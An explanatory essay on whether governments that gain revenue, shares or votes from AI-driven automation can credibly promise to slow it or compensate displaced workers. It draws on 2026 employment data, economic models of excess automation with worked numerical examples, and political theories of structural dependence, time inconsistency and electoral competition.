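# Can governments that profit from automation be trusted to restrain it?

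## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Automation is the use of machines, software included, to do work that people did before. Governments mostly welcome it, because it raises output, and with output come tax receipts, returns on public shareholdings and standing among other states. The same governments have the job of stepping in when a machine makes somebody's work worthless. They write employment law and pay unemployment benefit, and only they can tax or forbid a technology. Generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT, which write text and computer code on request) has made that second role more pressing, and some of the loudest calls for state intervention now come from the technology industry itself. A sceptical argument holds that nobody should rely on such intervention:

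1. Automation can impose losses on people that markets do not correct.
2. Only public authority can correct those losses.
3. Governments gain from the automation they would have to restrain.
4. Therefore governments' promises to correct the losses are doubtful.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives one argument for the first two steps. A firm that automates keeps all the savings in wages but bears only part of the resulting fall in consumer spending, and no voluntary agreement among firms holds. The word "only" in the second step is still too strong, because unions bargain over new machinery and some employers retrain people without being asked. The argument still works with the weaker claim that a large part of the loss can be addressed only by the state.

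The step from this premise to the conclusion is harder to defend. A government's promise to restrain automation isn't worthless just because the government profits from automation. Two more things have to be true. First, when the time comes to decide, the government must gain more from automation than it would lose by leaving it unrestrained, for example through angry voters or a larger benefits bill. Second, there must be no law, treaty or independent agency that can hold it to its promise. Most of the disagreement worth having is about those two assumptions.

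A government can also gain from automation without gaining from too much of it. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, excessive automation lowers both firm owners' profits and workers' income. On those assumptions, a treasury that took an equal share of every firm's profit would collect more if it restrained excessive automation. The conflict of interest should be greatest where the state's gains come from a few firms or one industry and the losses fall elsewhere.

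### Five terms, and a neighbouring idea

*Obsolescence* is the loss of a worker's or a skill's market value because a machine does the same work more cheaply. A translator of instruction manuals whose clients now offer a fifth of the old rate has suffered it, even if she still has plenty to translate. *Displacement* is the loss of a particular job or task to a machine, whether or not the worker finds other work. A bank cashier who moves to the mortgage desk when the branch installs machines has been displaced, even though he keeps his salary. Forecasts mostly concern displacement, but readers often mistake them for forecasts of something worse. In October 2026 Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could displace around 9% of American workers over a decade. IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026) points out that this projection covers people leaving their present positions, whether or not they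 find work afterwards.

*Correction* covers any public measure that slows, taxes or redirects automation, or compensates those it displaces. This includes wage insurance, in which the state temporarily makes up part of the difference when, for example, a bookkeeper loses her job and takes another at lower pay. An *invested government* gains revenue, asset value, votes or power when automation spreads, like a city that collects a fee on every driverless-taxi ride while its council decides how many driverless taxis to license. A *credible commitment* is a promise that its maker will still want to keep, or cannot easily break, when the time comes. For example, a resolution to save money becomes credible when the person locks the money in an account with a stiff penalty for early withdrawal.

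A government can sincerely promise to restrain automation while the industry is young and brings in little revenue. The temptation to break that promise comes later, once the government's budget depends on the money.

None of this requires *regulatory capture*, the process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. An industry sometimes captures its regulator through bribes, but more often through the prospect of well-paid jobs for inspectors, or just through the outlook they share when the agency has to hire its experts from the trade. Even if every lobbying office closed and officials were barred from industry jobs for life, an honest finance minister would still see that next year's budget depends on the growth she has promised to slow. Capture and budget dependence can occur together, and an outsider may then struggle to tell which one explains a lenient decision.

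### Four ways of being invested

The most obvious way a government can profit from automation is through tax revenue. When profits rise, so do receipts from taxes on them, but receipts from taxes on wages may fall, so whether a government gains on balance depends on its tax code. Some remedies would increase its stake in automation. Hindustan Times' *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse*, a May 2026 editorial, recommends levies on unusually high corporate profits, land and natural resources, so that the public captures income that once went to workers. That is a reasonable way to pay for a safety net, but it would make the safety net depend on the profits of automation.

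Ownership gives a government a stake through shares, held directly or through public funds. The same leading article reports that American politicians have talked of giving citizens shares in AI companies, and that a South Korean presidential adviser suggested a citizens' "dividend" from AI businesses. The Korean stock market fell 5% and the adviser backtracked. The article adds that a well-designed tax and a public shareholding differ little economically. They may differ more in how they affect the credibility of a promise of restraint, since a shareholding loses value the day a minister hints at restraint, while tax receipts shrink a year or two later. The Korean episode also illustrates structural dependence, in which governments' reliance on private investment limits their policies even without lobbying.

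Votes can push a government either way. A government that expects voters to reward growth has a reason to leave automation unrestrained. But voters also punish job losses, out of proportion to the number of people affected. Perhaps 2 million Americans lost their jobs between 1999 and 2011 because of Chinese competition, which Hindustan Times compares to a typical month of lay-offs in the United States. The resentment nevertheless helped carry Donald Trump to office and led to the highest tariffs since the 1930s. Office workers have more political clout than those factory workers had, and pressure from voters could quite suddenly turn an invested government into a restraining one.

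A government that profits from automation will not restrain it for people who have no vote. Economists at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, interviewed staff at 58 American firms that buy its products, and nine of the firms had cut back on outside contractors. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), a Hungarian account of the study, notes that much of this work had already gone abroad, and that one financial company had dropped well over a hundred foreign contractors. The American government shares in the gain from such a decision, and the contractors abroad cannot vote it out.

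The last of the four is rivalry with other states. A government that fears falling behind another in industry or arms loses something if it alone restrains automation, even if its citizens would welcome the restraint. Its promise of restraint is then only as reliable as its guess about what the rival will do. But rivalry does not rule out restraint. China has urged its companies to adopt AI and also not to lay off workers.

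### Slowing automation and compensating its losers

Brookings' framework *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies for workers into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". Two categories are enough for judging whether a government's promise is believable. A government can slow automation, or it can let automation proceed and compensate the people who lose out.

A government that profits from automation may be unreliable at slowing it but still reliable at compensating the people who lose work to it. Slowing automation reduces the government's gain at its source, whereas compensation is paid out of that gain and becomes easier to fund as the gain grows. The leading article also prefers compensation, calling it unwise to inhibit technology and favouring public wage insurance and Danish-style programmes in which the state helps people find and train for new occupations. A finance ministry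 could adopt these policies without giving up any growth.

Compensation also has weaknesses. It competes with other government spending, and the people who receive it may have little leverage once employers no longer need their labour. The leading article calls for governments to act early for a related reason, before those who collect the profits grow too powerful. Compensation also may not fix the underlying problem of excess automation. In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) raises living standards but does not change each firm's incentive to automate. Retraining reduces the excess, but only an automation tax, a charge on replacing labour with machines, eliminates it. Like cigarette duty, however, such a tax gives the government income from the activity it is meant to discourage.

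### The labour market in 2026

So far the measurable job losses are narrow, and economists dispute how much AI has to do with them. The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an August 2026 update of a Stanford study. It uses payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month and ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how far AI could do their tasks. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, while employment in the other three-fifths grew about 10%. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with the less exposed jobs, up from a 15% gap a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The decline reflects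 firms hiring fewer young workers rather than dismissing more of them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that these figures are descriptive, and there are other possible explanations. The Harvard economist David Deming, in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), dates the fall in junior hiring to about six months before ChatGPT's release and suspects remote work. Others point to the Federal Reserve, which began raising interest rates in March 2022. Neither explains the whole pattern in the payroll data. The gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 percentage points. It stays at 18 after adjusting for interest rates and falls to 15 after adjusting for remote work. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points, which is only marginally significant. Graduates may be having a bad few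 years for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be good at precisely what they learn in school, and the data can't yet distinguish between the two. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), takes a plausible middle position that other factors drove the decline around 2022 and that AI becomes a believable cause from about 2024.

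Nearly every source finds no general displacement. In the payroll sample, total employment rose about 6% over the period, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%. According to SIEPR, American unemployment has risen slightly less since 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI (0.77 percentage points) than among the least exposed (0.85). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment over the past three years, though on average they expected a cut of 0.7% over the next three. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI* finds no widespread displacement, but a larger risk to early-career and low-skilled workers. Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru* reports from the same survey that 11% of employers using AI had reduced staff in the previous year, while 39% had added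 staff. Of those that cut staff, 9% called AI the main reason, which is about 1% of all employers using AI.

Two sets of figures are less reassuring. American employers attributed 120,136 planned job cuts to AI between January and September 2026, about a fifth of all the cuts they announced. Economists treat such attributions warily, since a company that over-hired in the pandemic would rather blame AI. The European evidence is harder to dismiss. The credit insurer Coface and a French observatory of threatened jobs found that in France 10 extra percentage points of exposure to AI was associated with 12.4% lower growth in vacancies, with similar results in Germany and Sweden. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) adds that the French shortfall extends to posts requiring more than four years' experience, which is unexpected given the American payroll data. However, vacancy and employment figures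 can differ, because an experienced worker who keeps her job counts as employed even if nobody is advertising a job like hers. Coface also does not claim to have isolated AI as the cause.

For the argument about governments, how people lose work matters as much as how much work they lose. In the Anthropic interviews, only two of the 58 firms had eliminated a job, while two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. The sample is small and consists entirely of Anthropic customers, but the payroll data point the same way. People who are never hired get no redundancy notice and usually don't know that AI was involved. Wage insurance and severance rules would not cover them, and a government that broke a promise to them would face very few consequences.

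### What would count as evidence

While the losses remain small and disputed, a cautious government and one that profits from automation behave alike, so the lack of an automation tax in a country today is weak evidence of its government's motives. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty does not justify delay, and the leading article warns that governments that wait for conclusive proof will act too late. A government that profits from automation has a continuing reason to prefer waiting, though at present it can wait in good faith.

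Comparisons make better tests. The claim gains support if governments with a large stake in automation do less to slow it or compensate displaced workers than similar governments with a small stake, or if they abandon promised measures once their budgets depend on the industry. It loses support if governments with a large stake restrain automation despite visible harm to their own interests and continue after an election. It also loses support if governments with hardly any stake are just as passive, because ignorance or conviction would then be enough to explain the passivity. Slowing and compensating need separate tests, because a state that refuses to slow automation at all but fully compensates displaced workers would confirm half of the claim and refute the other half.

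Different steps of the claim need different kinds of evidence. Economic models address whether there is a loss that only the state can correct, and political theory addresses why a gain should influence a government's decisions. Public accounts show how large the gain is. Evidence of how governments behave comes from the British and French responses to early machinery, the record of regulators with a stake in other industries, and what governments have done about automation since 2017. Surveys of voters and officials help assess the electoral motive, and the design of institutions helps show whether anything can bind an unwilling government. Evidence of behaviour deserves the most weight, but almost every government wants growth and has rivals, so comparisons between governments can isolate the effect of revenue or shareholdings far better than the effect of votes or national competition.

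## Economic models of when automation needs correcting

In standard economics, losing a job to a machine does not by itself justify slowing automation. If the machine saves more than the worker loses, a government can allow it and compensate the worker, leaving both sides better off. The case for slowing automation usually rests on an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. A firm that ignores such a cost may automate too much, even by a standard that ignores how income is distributed. In one recent model, the cost arises because automating firms destroy each other's sales. In another, it arises because displaced workers run short of money while they move to new occupations.

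### Firms that lose each other's customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model an industry of identical firms. Each firm has one worker per task and decides what share of its tasks to give to AI. AI costs less than a worker, but each additional task is harder to integrate than the last. Workers spend part of their wages on the industry's product, and in the basic version of the model, owners spend nothing on it. A displaced worker recovers some of her lost wage through a new job or benefits, and the industry loses what she would have spent on its product from the rest. Because all the firms sell at the same price, they share the lost sales equally.

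In an industry of ten firms, a firm that automates a task bears only a tenth of the resulting lost sales. Each firm automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, where *s* is the saving per task, *ℓ* is the lost sales per task, *N* is the number of firms and *k* is how steeply integration costs rise. The firms' joint profit is highest when each automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*, so the excess is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, provided both shares lie between 0 and 1. Maximum joint profit is a cautious target because it gives no weight to workers, and a government that also valued their income would want even less automation.

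Excess automation grows with the number of competitors and disappears under monopoly, because a single firm bears all the lost sales. Suppose AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income. With very many firms, each automates twice as much as would be best for all of them. Firms do this even if they foresee the lost sales, because automating is profitable whatever the others do. Better AI increases the excess. A firm whose AI produces more than its workers did expects to take customers from its rivals, but when every firm does the same, none gains any.

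### A worked example

In this much simplified example with invented numbers, ten firms each pay a worker 20 to do a task that AI can do for 18. Integrating the AI costs nothing, so automating the task saves 2. Workers spend half their wages on the industry's product and find no other income if displaced, so each automated task reduces the industry's sales by 10.

In an example with ten firms, a firm that automates one task saves 2, but all ten firms lose 1 each in sales. The firm that automates gains 1, while the ten together lose 8. If all ten automate one task, each saves 2 and loses 10 in sales, for a combined net loss of 80. Yet a firm that did not automate while the other nine did would lose 9 instead of 8. With only five firms, each would bear 2 of the lost sales from a task it automated, exactly what it saved, so none would have a reason to automate.

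Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas set the automation tax at *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), here 10 × 9/10 = 9 per task. The firm already bears 1, so the tax makes it face the full loss of 10. Any charge above 1 would stop automation in this example, because the firm's private gain is only 1. The higher charge matters when savings differ between tasks. AI that saved 6 per task would still leave the industry 4 worse off, and a charge of 9 would prevent it but one just over 1 would not. AI that saved 12 would leave the industry 2 better off, and firms would still adopt it despite the charge of 9.

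### Why a profits tax and a voluntary bargain fail

The six measures that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare differ in whether they change what a firm gains from automating one more task.

| Measure | In the worked example | Excess automation in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Every firm sells more, whether or not it automates | Unchanged |
| Tax on profits | A 30% tax cuts the firm's gain from 1 to 0.7 | Unchanged |
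| Retraining | If displaced workers recover half their wages, lost sales per task fall from 10 to 5 | Smaller |
| Profit shares for workers | Even if workers received all profits, each firm would count a loss of about 1.8 against its saving of 2 | Smaller |
| Voluntary agreement | A firm that breaks the agreement gains 1 per task | Remains unless every firm joins and complies |
| Automation tax | A charge of 9 makes the firm face the full loss of 10 | Eliminated |

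A tax on profits takes the same fraction of a firm's profit whether or not the firm automates, so it doesn't change which choice is most profitable. People often confuse it with an automation tax, which a firm can avoid by keeping the worker. A profits tax gives a government that is invested in automation more money from it without slowing it. If the government spent the proceeds on retraining, excess automation would shrink, but only because of the retraining.

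Voluntary bargains to limit automation fail even when the parties can negotiate freely. In the worked example, three firms deciding jointly would lose 3 in sales for each task they automated and save only 2, so they would hold back. But each of the three would gain 1 per task by breaking the agreement, and the seven firms outside it would automate anyway. Firms also can't see how far their rivals have automated, and a rival's investment is hard to reverse once made. A bargain between a firm and its own workers doesn't address most of the problem, because nine-tenths of the lost sales fall on other firms. Severance pay reduces excess automation by restoring some of the workers' spending, but would eliminate the excess only if it replaced all of that spending.

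The same test helps assess current proposals. Fortune (2026) lists several, including wealth taxes, which Senator Elizabeth Warren favours, and charges on computing power or on tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. A wealth tax, like the profits tax in the model, would probably not change the firm's choice. A token charge would, but it would fall as heavily on a translator who checks her work with AI as on an agency that replaces her. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Vinod Khosla want drastic tax cuts for workers. If such cuts made workers cheaper to employ, they would reduce the saving from automation, and in the worked example a reduction of slightly more than 1 per task would be enough to save the job. The treasury would then lose revenue by restraining automation instead of gaining it.

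The government can estimate the rate for an automation tax from industry-wide figures on wages, spending and re-employment, but to collect the tax it must know how many tasks each firm has automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest getting this information from compulsory reporting, payroll records and audits of what firms buy. They point out that the rate need not be exact, because in their model the loss grows with the square of the excess automation, so the first reductions bring the largest benefit.

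### Where the lost spending goes

When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend their profits on the industry's product, the excess shrinks. It disappears only if owners spend enough of each saving there to replace what the displaced worker no longer spends. In the worked example, owners would have to spend five times what they saved, which is impossible. If AI saved 12 per task, they would have to spend five-sixths of the saving in that one industry.

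This reply is weaker than it looks, because the model tracks spending in only one industry. An owner who puts his savings into a new house or a power station is paying someone outside the model. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with many industries would show a larger problem, since laid-off workers cut back on everything. That is right if total spending falls. But if spending only shifts between industries, other industries gain what this one loses, and their model cannot show which of these happens.

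The basic version also assumes that AI produces the same amount per task as a worker, so restraint costs consumers nothing. When AI produces more, prices fall. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare leaves out this benefit because it counts money, not goods.

Another objection is that automation has often created new occupations that eventually employed people at higher wages. The model allows for this through the share of lost income that displaced workers recover. If they recover all of it, firms no longer automate too much. If they end up earning more than before, each automating firm creates sales for its rivals, firms automate too little, and the right policy is a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think a tax is the right policy for most economies, because studies of earlier displacement consistently found large and lasting losses of earnings.

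The model describes a weakness that would matter if automation displaced workers faster than they found new jobs. Otherwise, the effect may be too small to detect, and the model doesn't imply that the harm is already visible. The sign would be profits falling during mass lay-offs, since a technology that cuts costs ordinarily raises profits. The model predicts this in fragmented industries such as customer support, and less among the dominant technology companies. The employment figures for 2026 show no displacement on the necessary scale, so the model gives a reason to prepare an automation tax but only a weak reason to charge the full rate now.

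A country that was alone in taxing automation might also see the automated work move abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend international coordination, or border charges like those some governments use in carbon policy. Border charges would be hard to apply to the industries they worry about most, because services such as automated customer support arrive over the internet instead of passing through customs as steel does.

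### Workers who cannot borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) gives a different argument for slowing automation, which would hold even for a single firm without competitors. In its model, machines can take over some occupations but not others. Automation lowers wages in the first group and raises them in the second, because the two kinds of work complement each other. Workers in the automated occupations would like to move, but they only occasionally get the chance. Many of those who move go through unemployment or retraining, and they are permanently less productive in the new occupation because some of their skills don't transfer.

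A displaced clerk can therefore expect her income to drop and later partly recover. She would like to borrow against her later wages, but nobody will lend to her, so a thousand dollars this year is worth far more to her than the same amount in ten years. The firm discounts future income at the market interest rate, which reflects the preferences of people who aren't short of cash. Automation cuts her pay early, while much of the gain in output comes later, as workers move to occupations where they produce more. The firm is willing to trade income now for output later at a rate she would refuse. Slower automation gives her more income in the years when she most needs it.

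This argument does not depend on favoring the poor over the rich. In the simpler version of the model, Beraja and Zorzi combine a tax on automation with measures that slow the movement of workers between occupations. Those measures protect people already in the other occupations, whose wages fall when newcomers arrive. The combination leaves displaced workers better off and nobody worse off. Beraja and Zorzi also find that a government that saw no value in permanently shifting income between groups would still tax automation. Much earlier work justifies such a tax only as a way to redistribute income. In a January 2022 draft, Beraja and Zorzi place the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in this earlier line of work, in which automation is efficient and governments give up some efficiency for more equality.

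To estimate how much a government should slow automation, Beraja and Zorzi fit a richer model to the American economy since 1980. Without intervention, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level. Under the best policy, it takes 22. That policy taxes investment in automation at about 5% initially, raises the rate to between 6.5% and 7% over a decade, and lowers it to roughly zero by year 25. The tax is no longer needed after that because displaced workers have finished moving to other work and young people can choose their occupations knowing which ones have been automated.

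The policy's overall gain is modest, at 0.20% of consumption. Workers in the automated occupations gain 0.80%, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. This version leaves out the measures that would compensate the other workers. The overall gain stays between 0.19% and 0.29% when Beraja and Zorzi vary the assumptions of the published model. In the working paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) had put it at 4%, twenty times as much, so the direction of the result seems more reliable than its size.

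Compensation alone, which an invested government would rather offer, could achieve the same for displaced workers, but it would be expensive. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the government would have to give the average worker in an automated occupation $19,116 in wage supplements, about $1.1 trillion in all. Congress budgeted $551 million in 2022 for Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers who lose jobs to foreign competition. Even if that budget continued indefinitely, its present value would be only about $27.6 billion.

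It is uncertain how well the argument fits AI. Beraja and Zorzi note that language AI tends to affect better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily than cashiers or drivers, which weakens the case for a tax. But slowing automation brings larger gains when the wage gap between occupations opens faster than in the past, as it might with AI.

Automating junior tasks may also harm young workers, because those tasks teach the skills needed for senior ones. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) model an economy in which the young choose between higher wages now and experience that pays off later, and study how automating junior tasks affects long-run output. Graduates who miss that training may not see their incomes recover as displaced workers can expect to in Beraja and Zorzi's model.

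### Telling a replacement from an assistant

Both models concern technology that replaces workers, so a tax based on either model has to identify that technology. This is manageable for automated checkouts, but Beraja and Zorzi concede that it could be harder for AI algorithms, since an office can use the same program to help an accountant or to replace one.

Some economists want governments to go further and steer invention towards tools that assist workers. They mainly object to "so-so" technology, which displaces people without raising productivity enough to create work elsewhere. The usual example is supermarket self-checkout, where customers do the cashier's job and the shop saves little. Some evidence suggests that such automation is common. MIT's *Study*, a university news article, reports research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo on American automation between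 1980 and 2016. They found that firms often automated the jobs of workers who earned more than similar workers elsewhere, and that this inefficient targeting offset 60% to 90% of the productivity gains. If that is right, slowing the least useful automation would reduce output only slightly.

Economic Innovation Group's *AI*, an essay from an American research organisation, argues that officials can't pick out such technologies in advance. They would have to predict whether workers will use a tool or lose their jobs to it, how much it will raise productivity, and whether any new jobs will appear in the same firm or among its suppliers and customers. They would also have to guess which later inventions will depend on it. Four years after inventing the laser, its inventor was still looking for uses for it. The essay adds that AI companies know far more than their regulators, and could use vague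 rules about good and bad technology to keep out smaller competitors.

Economic Innovation Group's main historical example is the automatic telephone exchange, which replaced operators when theirs was among the most common jobs for American women. Many operators were still out of work years later or had moved to worse-paid jobs, while later generations of young women found other work. The automatic switches eventually led to modern digital networks, and the group concludes that governments should help the workers and leave the technology alone. The example is a better argument against banning automation than against delaying it. Beraja and Zorzi describe the same pattern, in which incumbents suffer while newcomers adjust, and their tax would only have delayed the switches by some years.

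A government could avoid judging software by charging firms when they lay off workers. Beraja and Zorzi suggest compulsory severance pay or higher payroll taxes after lay-offs caused by automation. But an employer can always blame lay-offs on a weak market, and the charge would miss firms that stop hiring instead.

### What each correction demands of a government

Steering requires the most information, because officials must forecast the effects of inventions that hardly anyone has used yet. An automation tax requires a count of automated tasks, and wage supplements require a list of the people who lost income to machines. A basic income or a profits tax needs neither. Firms hold much of the missing information and have reasons to withhold it. In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) cites his own work with H. Li, which finds that policymakers have difficulty getting AI developers to reveal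 what they know about possible harms, and that this gets harder as competition among developers increases.

A government's ability to sustain a policy matters because the harm and the remedy both take time. Beraja and Zorzi's tax has to rise for about ten years and then fall for another fifteen, a period longer than six American presidential terms. Each new government would have to resist abolishing the tax early, and the last ones would have to give up the revenue once the tax had served its purpose. Starting late would also lose much of the benefit, because most of the useful slowing happens in the first decade. Callander describes regulation as a race in which officials learn about a technology's harms only as people use it, while the industry's growth gives it the political strength to block regulation. A government may therefore be unable to impose the right tax by the time it knows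 what that tax is.

The two models differ most in how much output a government must give up to restrain automation. In the basic version of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, it gives up none, though restraint would reduce output if AI produced more than the workers it replaced. Beraja and Zorzi's tax delays gains in output and lowers firms' value and dividends, so a treasury that owned shares would lose money by choosing the policy that was best for the country.

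## Political theories of why a government that gains from growth may not act

Political theorists and economists give several reasons why a government that gains from automation might not restrain it. Investors may take their money elsewhere, or a promise that made sense in advance may stop making sense once firms have acted. Voters may prefer a share of the profits to a limit on automation. In the long run, a state that no longer needs its citizens' work may lose its reason to look after them. However, purely self-interested politicians don't always leave automation unrestrained, and some would restrain it too much.

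### Investors who punish reform without conspiring

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in "The Market as Prison" (1982) that many reforms bring their own punishment, in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, summarises the reasoning. A government can forbid a firm to do something, but it can't compel anyone to invest, hire workers or lower prices, so it has to make those things worth doing. If it doubled the minimum wage overnight, employers would hire fewer people, some investors would move their money abroad, and the government would have to answer for the unemployment. This can happen without a plan or any lobbying, because each investor only has to notice better returns elsewhere.

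A tax on replacing clerks with software could bring the same punishment. A bank planning a new back office might open it in a neighbouring country without ever threatening to do so, and ministers would see only that investment had fallen. Parties that expected this would leave the tax out of their programmes. Structural dependence is therefore hard to observe, because many of the reforms it rules out are never proposed. In *Politics is no Match for Business*, Blokland finds a more visible example in the dealings between a social democratic government in the German state of Brandenburg and Elon Musk, whose company Tesla had opened a factory there.

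Lindblom thought that no market society could become fully democratic for this reason, though he also noted that no democratic state had ever arisen without a market. He didn't claim that reform was impossible. Farrelly concludes that a government should go ahead with a reform when its likely benefits outweigh the likely punishment. Businesses also depend on governments. A New York Review of Books review of Lindblom's earlier book, *Politics and Markets*, gives his general rule that markets exist only under the protection of political authority.

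Lindblom also suggested that a government could offset strict regulation with financial generosity, for example by guaranteeing profits. For automation, a government could introduce an automation tax and cut the tax on profits by a similar amount. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a profits tax has no effect on how much firms automate, so cutting it wouldn't undo the restraint. Investors as a group would pay about as much as before, so fewer of them would have a reason to leave. The treasury would give up the extra revenue, which an invested government might find the hardest part.

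Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, examined the idea with a formal model and concluded that it is false for policies already in place. With the right taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners of capital is compatible with continued private investment. But the idea may be true of policies that investors expect but the government has not yet introduced, because a policy that would not reduce investment once in force can still reduce it while investors wait.

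A tax on profits from which firms can deduct everything they invest illustrates both parts of this. Suppose the rate is 40% and an investor spends 100 on a machine. The deduction gives her 40 back, so the machine costs her 60. If it later brings in 110, she pays 44 in tax and keeps 66. She has earned 10% on her 60, the same rate she would have earned on 100 without the tax, so she has no reason to invest less. Now suppose the government announces the tax this year and introduces it next year. If she buys the machine now, she pays the full 100 and still keeps only 66, so she will wait until the tax is in place.

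Restraint is therefore most at risk between the proposal of a tax and its passage into law, a period that in a democracy can include an election. Ministers would see investment fall during the debate, and might abandon the tax before investment recovered, even though an automation tax is meant to cause some of that fall. Announcing a tax that covers only tasks automated after a certain date would also speed up displacement, because firms would have a reason to automate before then. Taxing all automated tasks, however old, would remove that reason.

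Data on governments support a weak version of Lindblom's argument. *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations* (Swank 1992) studied 16 rich democracies between 1965 and 1984. Low business investment went together with cuts in the corporate tax burden, especially during economic crises, when governments also cut personal income taxes. But the response was fairly small, and Swank concludes that governments had choices. Some may have cut corporate taxes as part of a package that also gave their supporters what they wanted. These findings concern taxes in an age of factories, and they may understate the problem where a firm can serve the same customers with software running in another country.

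The AI industry also owns assets that it can't move. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences*, a political science preprint, describes how AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and increased business investment in fixed assets. A company planning a data centre can threaten to build it elsewhere. Once the data centre is finished, the company can no longer make that threat and has to worry about whether the government will keep the promises that attracted it.

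### Promises worth making but not worth keeping

Economists call a policy time-inconsistent when it is the best plan in advance but no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. For example, a parent might threaten to cancel a holiday if the children misbehave. The threat is useful beforehand, but if the children misbehave anyway, carrying it out means the parent loses the holiday too.

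Suppose that restraining automation would reduce a country's growth by 5 units. If the government imposes the restraint after firms have displaced workers, it relieves 3 units of harm. If firms had expected the restraint from the start, they would have displaced fewer workers, which would have prevented another 4 units of harm. The promise is worth making in advance because it would avoid 7 units of harm for 5 units of lost growth. Once firms have made their decisions, the government can no longer prevent the 4 units of harm. Restraint would now relieve only 3 units and still reduce growth by 5, so the government breaks its promise. Firms can work this out in advance, so they disbelieve the promise and automate anyway, and the country suffers all 7 units of harm.

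In this example, even a government that cared only about its citizens' welfare would break the promise, and would be right to do so at the time. Nobody is dishonest, and the government doesn't need to own any shares, since the lost growth could belong entirely to the citizens.

A government's stake in automation makes the problem worse by raising its cost of restraint. If restraint costs the government less than 3, it will keep its promise without outside pressure. If the cost is between 3 and 7, the promise is sensible but hard to believe. Above 7, the government wouldn't want restraint even in advance. Suppose the treasury gives extra weight to its own revenue, so that a cost of 5 to the country counts as 8 to the government. The government would then oppose a restraint that would leave the country 2 better off. It might announce the restraint anyway to please voters, and outsiders could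 not easily distinguish this from a sincere promise that had become too expensive to keep.

This problem is less severe for compensation. A payment to displaced workers is most useful after the harm has happened, which is when the government decides whether to pay. If it can relieve 3 units of harm for less than 3, it has no reason to break its promise. But the country would still suffer the 4 units of harm that a believable promise of restraint would have avoided.

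The usual reply to time inconsistency is that governments have reputations to protect. Suppose the same choice comes up every year with a new group of firms, and firms never again believe a government that has broken its promise. Breaking it saves 2 this year, because restraint would lose the government 5 and relieve only 3. But it gives up 2 in every later year, because a believed promise brings 7 for a loss of 5. A government that cares equally about this year and the next two should therefore keep its word. Reputation has this effect only if nobody knows which year will be the last. In a known last year, the government would break its promise and firms would expect it to. It would then have no reputation to protect in the year before, so it would break its promise that year too, and so on back to the first year.

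Reputation is therefore a better safeguard when automation spreads gradually from industry to industry than when it displaces most of the people it will ever displace within a few years. It also does little to restrain ministers who expect to lose the next election. In this example, a law or an independent agency that imposed a penalty of more than 2 for breaking the promise would solve the problem, provided the government couldn't easily undo it.

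Time inconsistency can hurt the industry as well. A government that wants data centres has a reason to promise low taxes, then to raise them once the owners have paid for the buildings. Investors who foresee this will build less. The investor with the machine also waits because she fears a tax on money she has already spent.

### Voters who would rather share the profits

Elections should make a government care about displaced workers, but that may not lead it to slow automation. *Democratic regulation of AI in the workplace* (Roy and Saha, 2025) models two parties that compete for a majority by promising how far to limit automation and how to share the extra income it creates. AI threatens low-skilled workers more than high-skilled ones. In this type of model, the voter in the middle usually decides the election, because a party that wins her vote also wins everyone on one side of her.

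If automation is highly productive, both parties promise as much of it as possible. Every worker then risks redundancy, but the government shares the entire surplus among the working population. Most workers can expect to receive more than their old wage, and workers as a whole are as well off as possible. If automation produces only a small surplus, the parties promise to limit it. The limit protects high-skilled workers, including the worker of median skill, but low-skilled workers can still lose their jobs and receive nothing when they do.

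Suppose, using invented numbers, that the worker in the middle of the skill ranking earns 10, and full automation would give her an even chance of losing her job. If the surplus also paid every worker 8, she could expect 5 from her job and 8 from the surplus, or 13 in all, and she would vote for automation. If it paid only 3, she could expect 8 in all, and she would prefer a limit that protected her job. Such a limit need not protect workers ranked below her, because a party can win without their votes and so has no reason to spend money on them.

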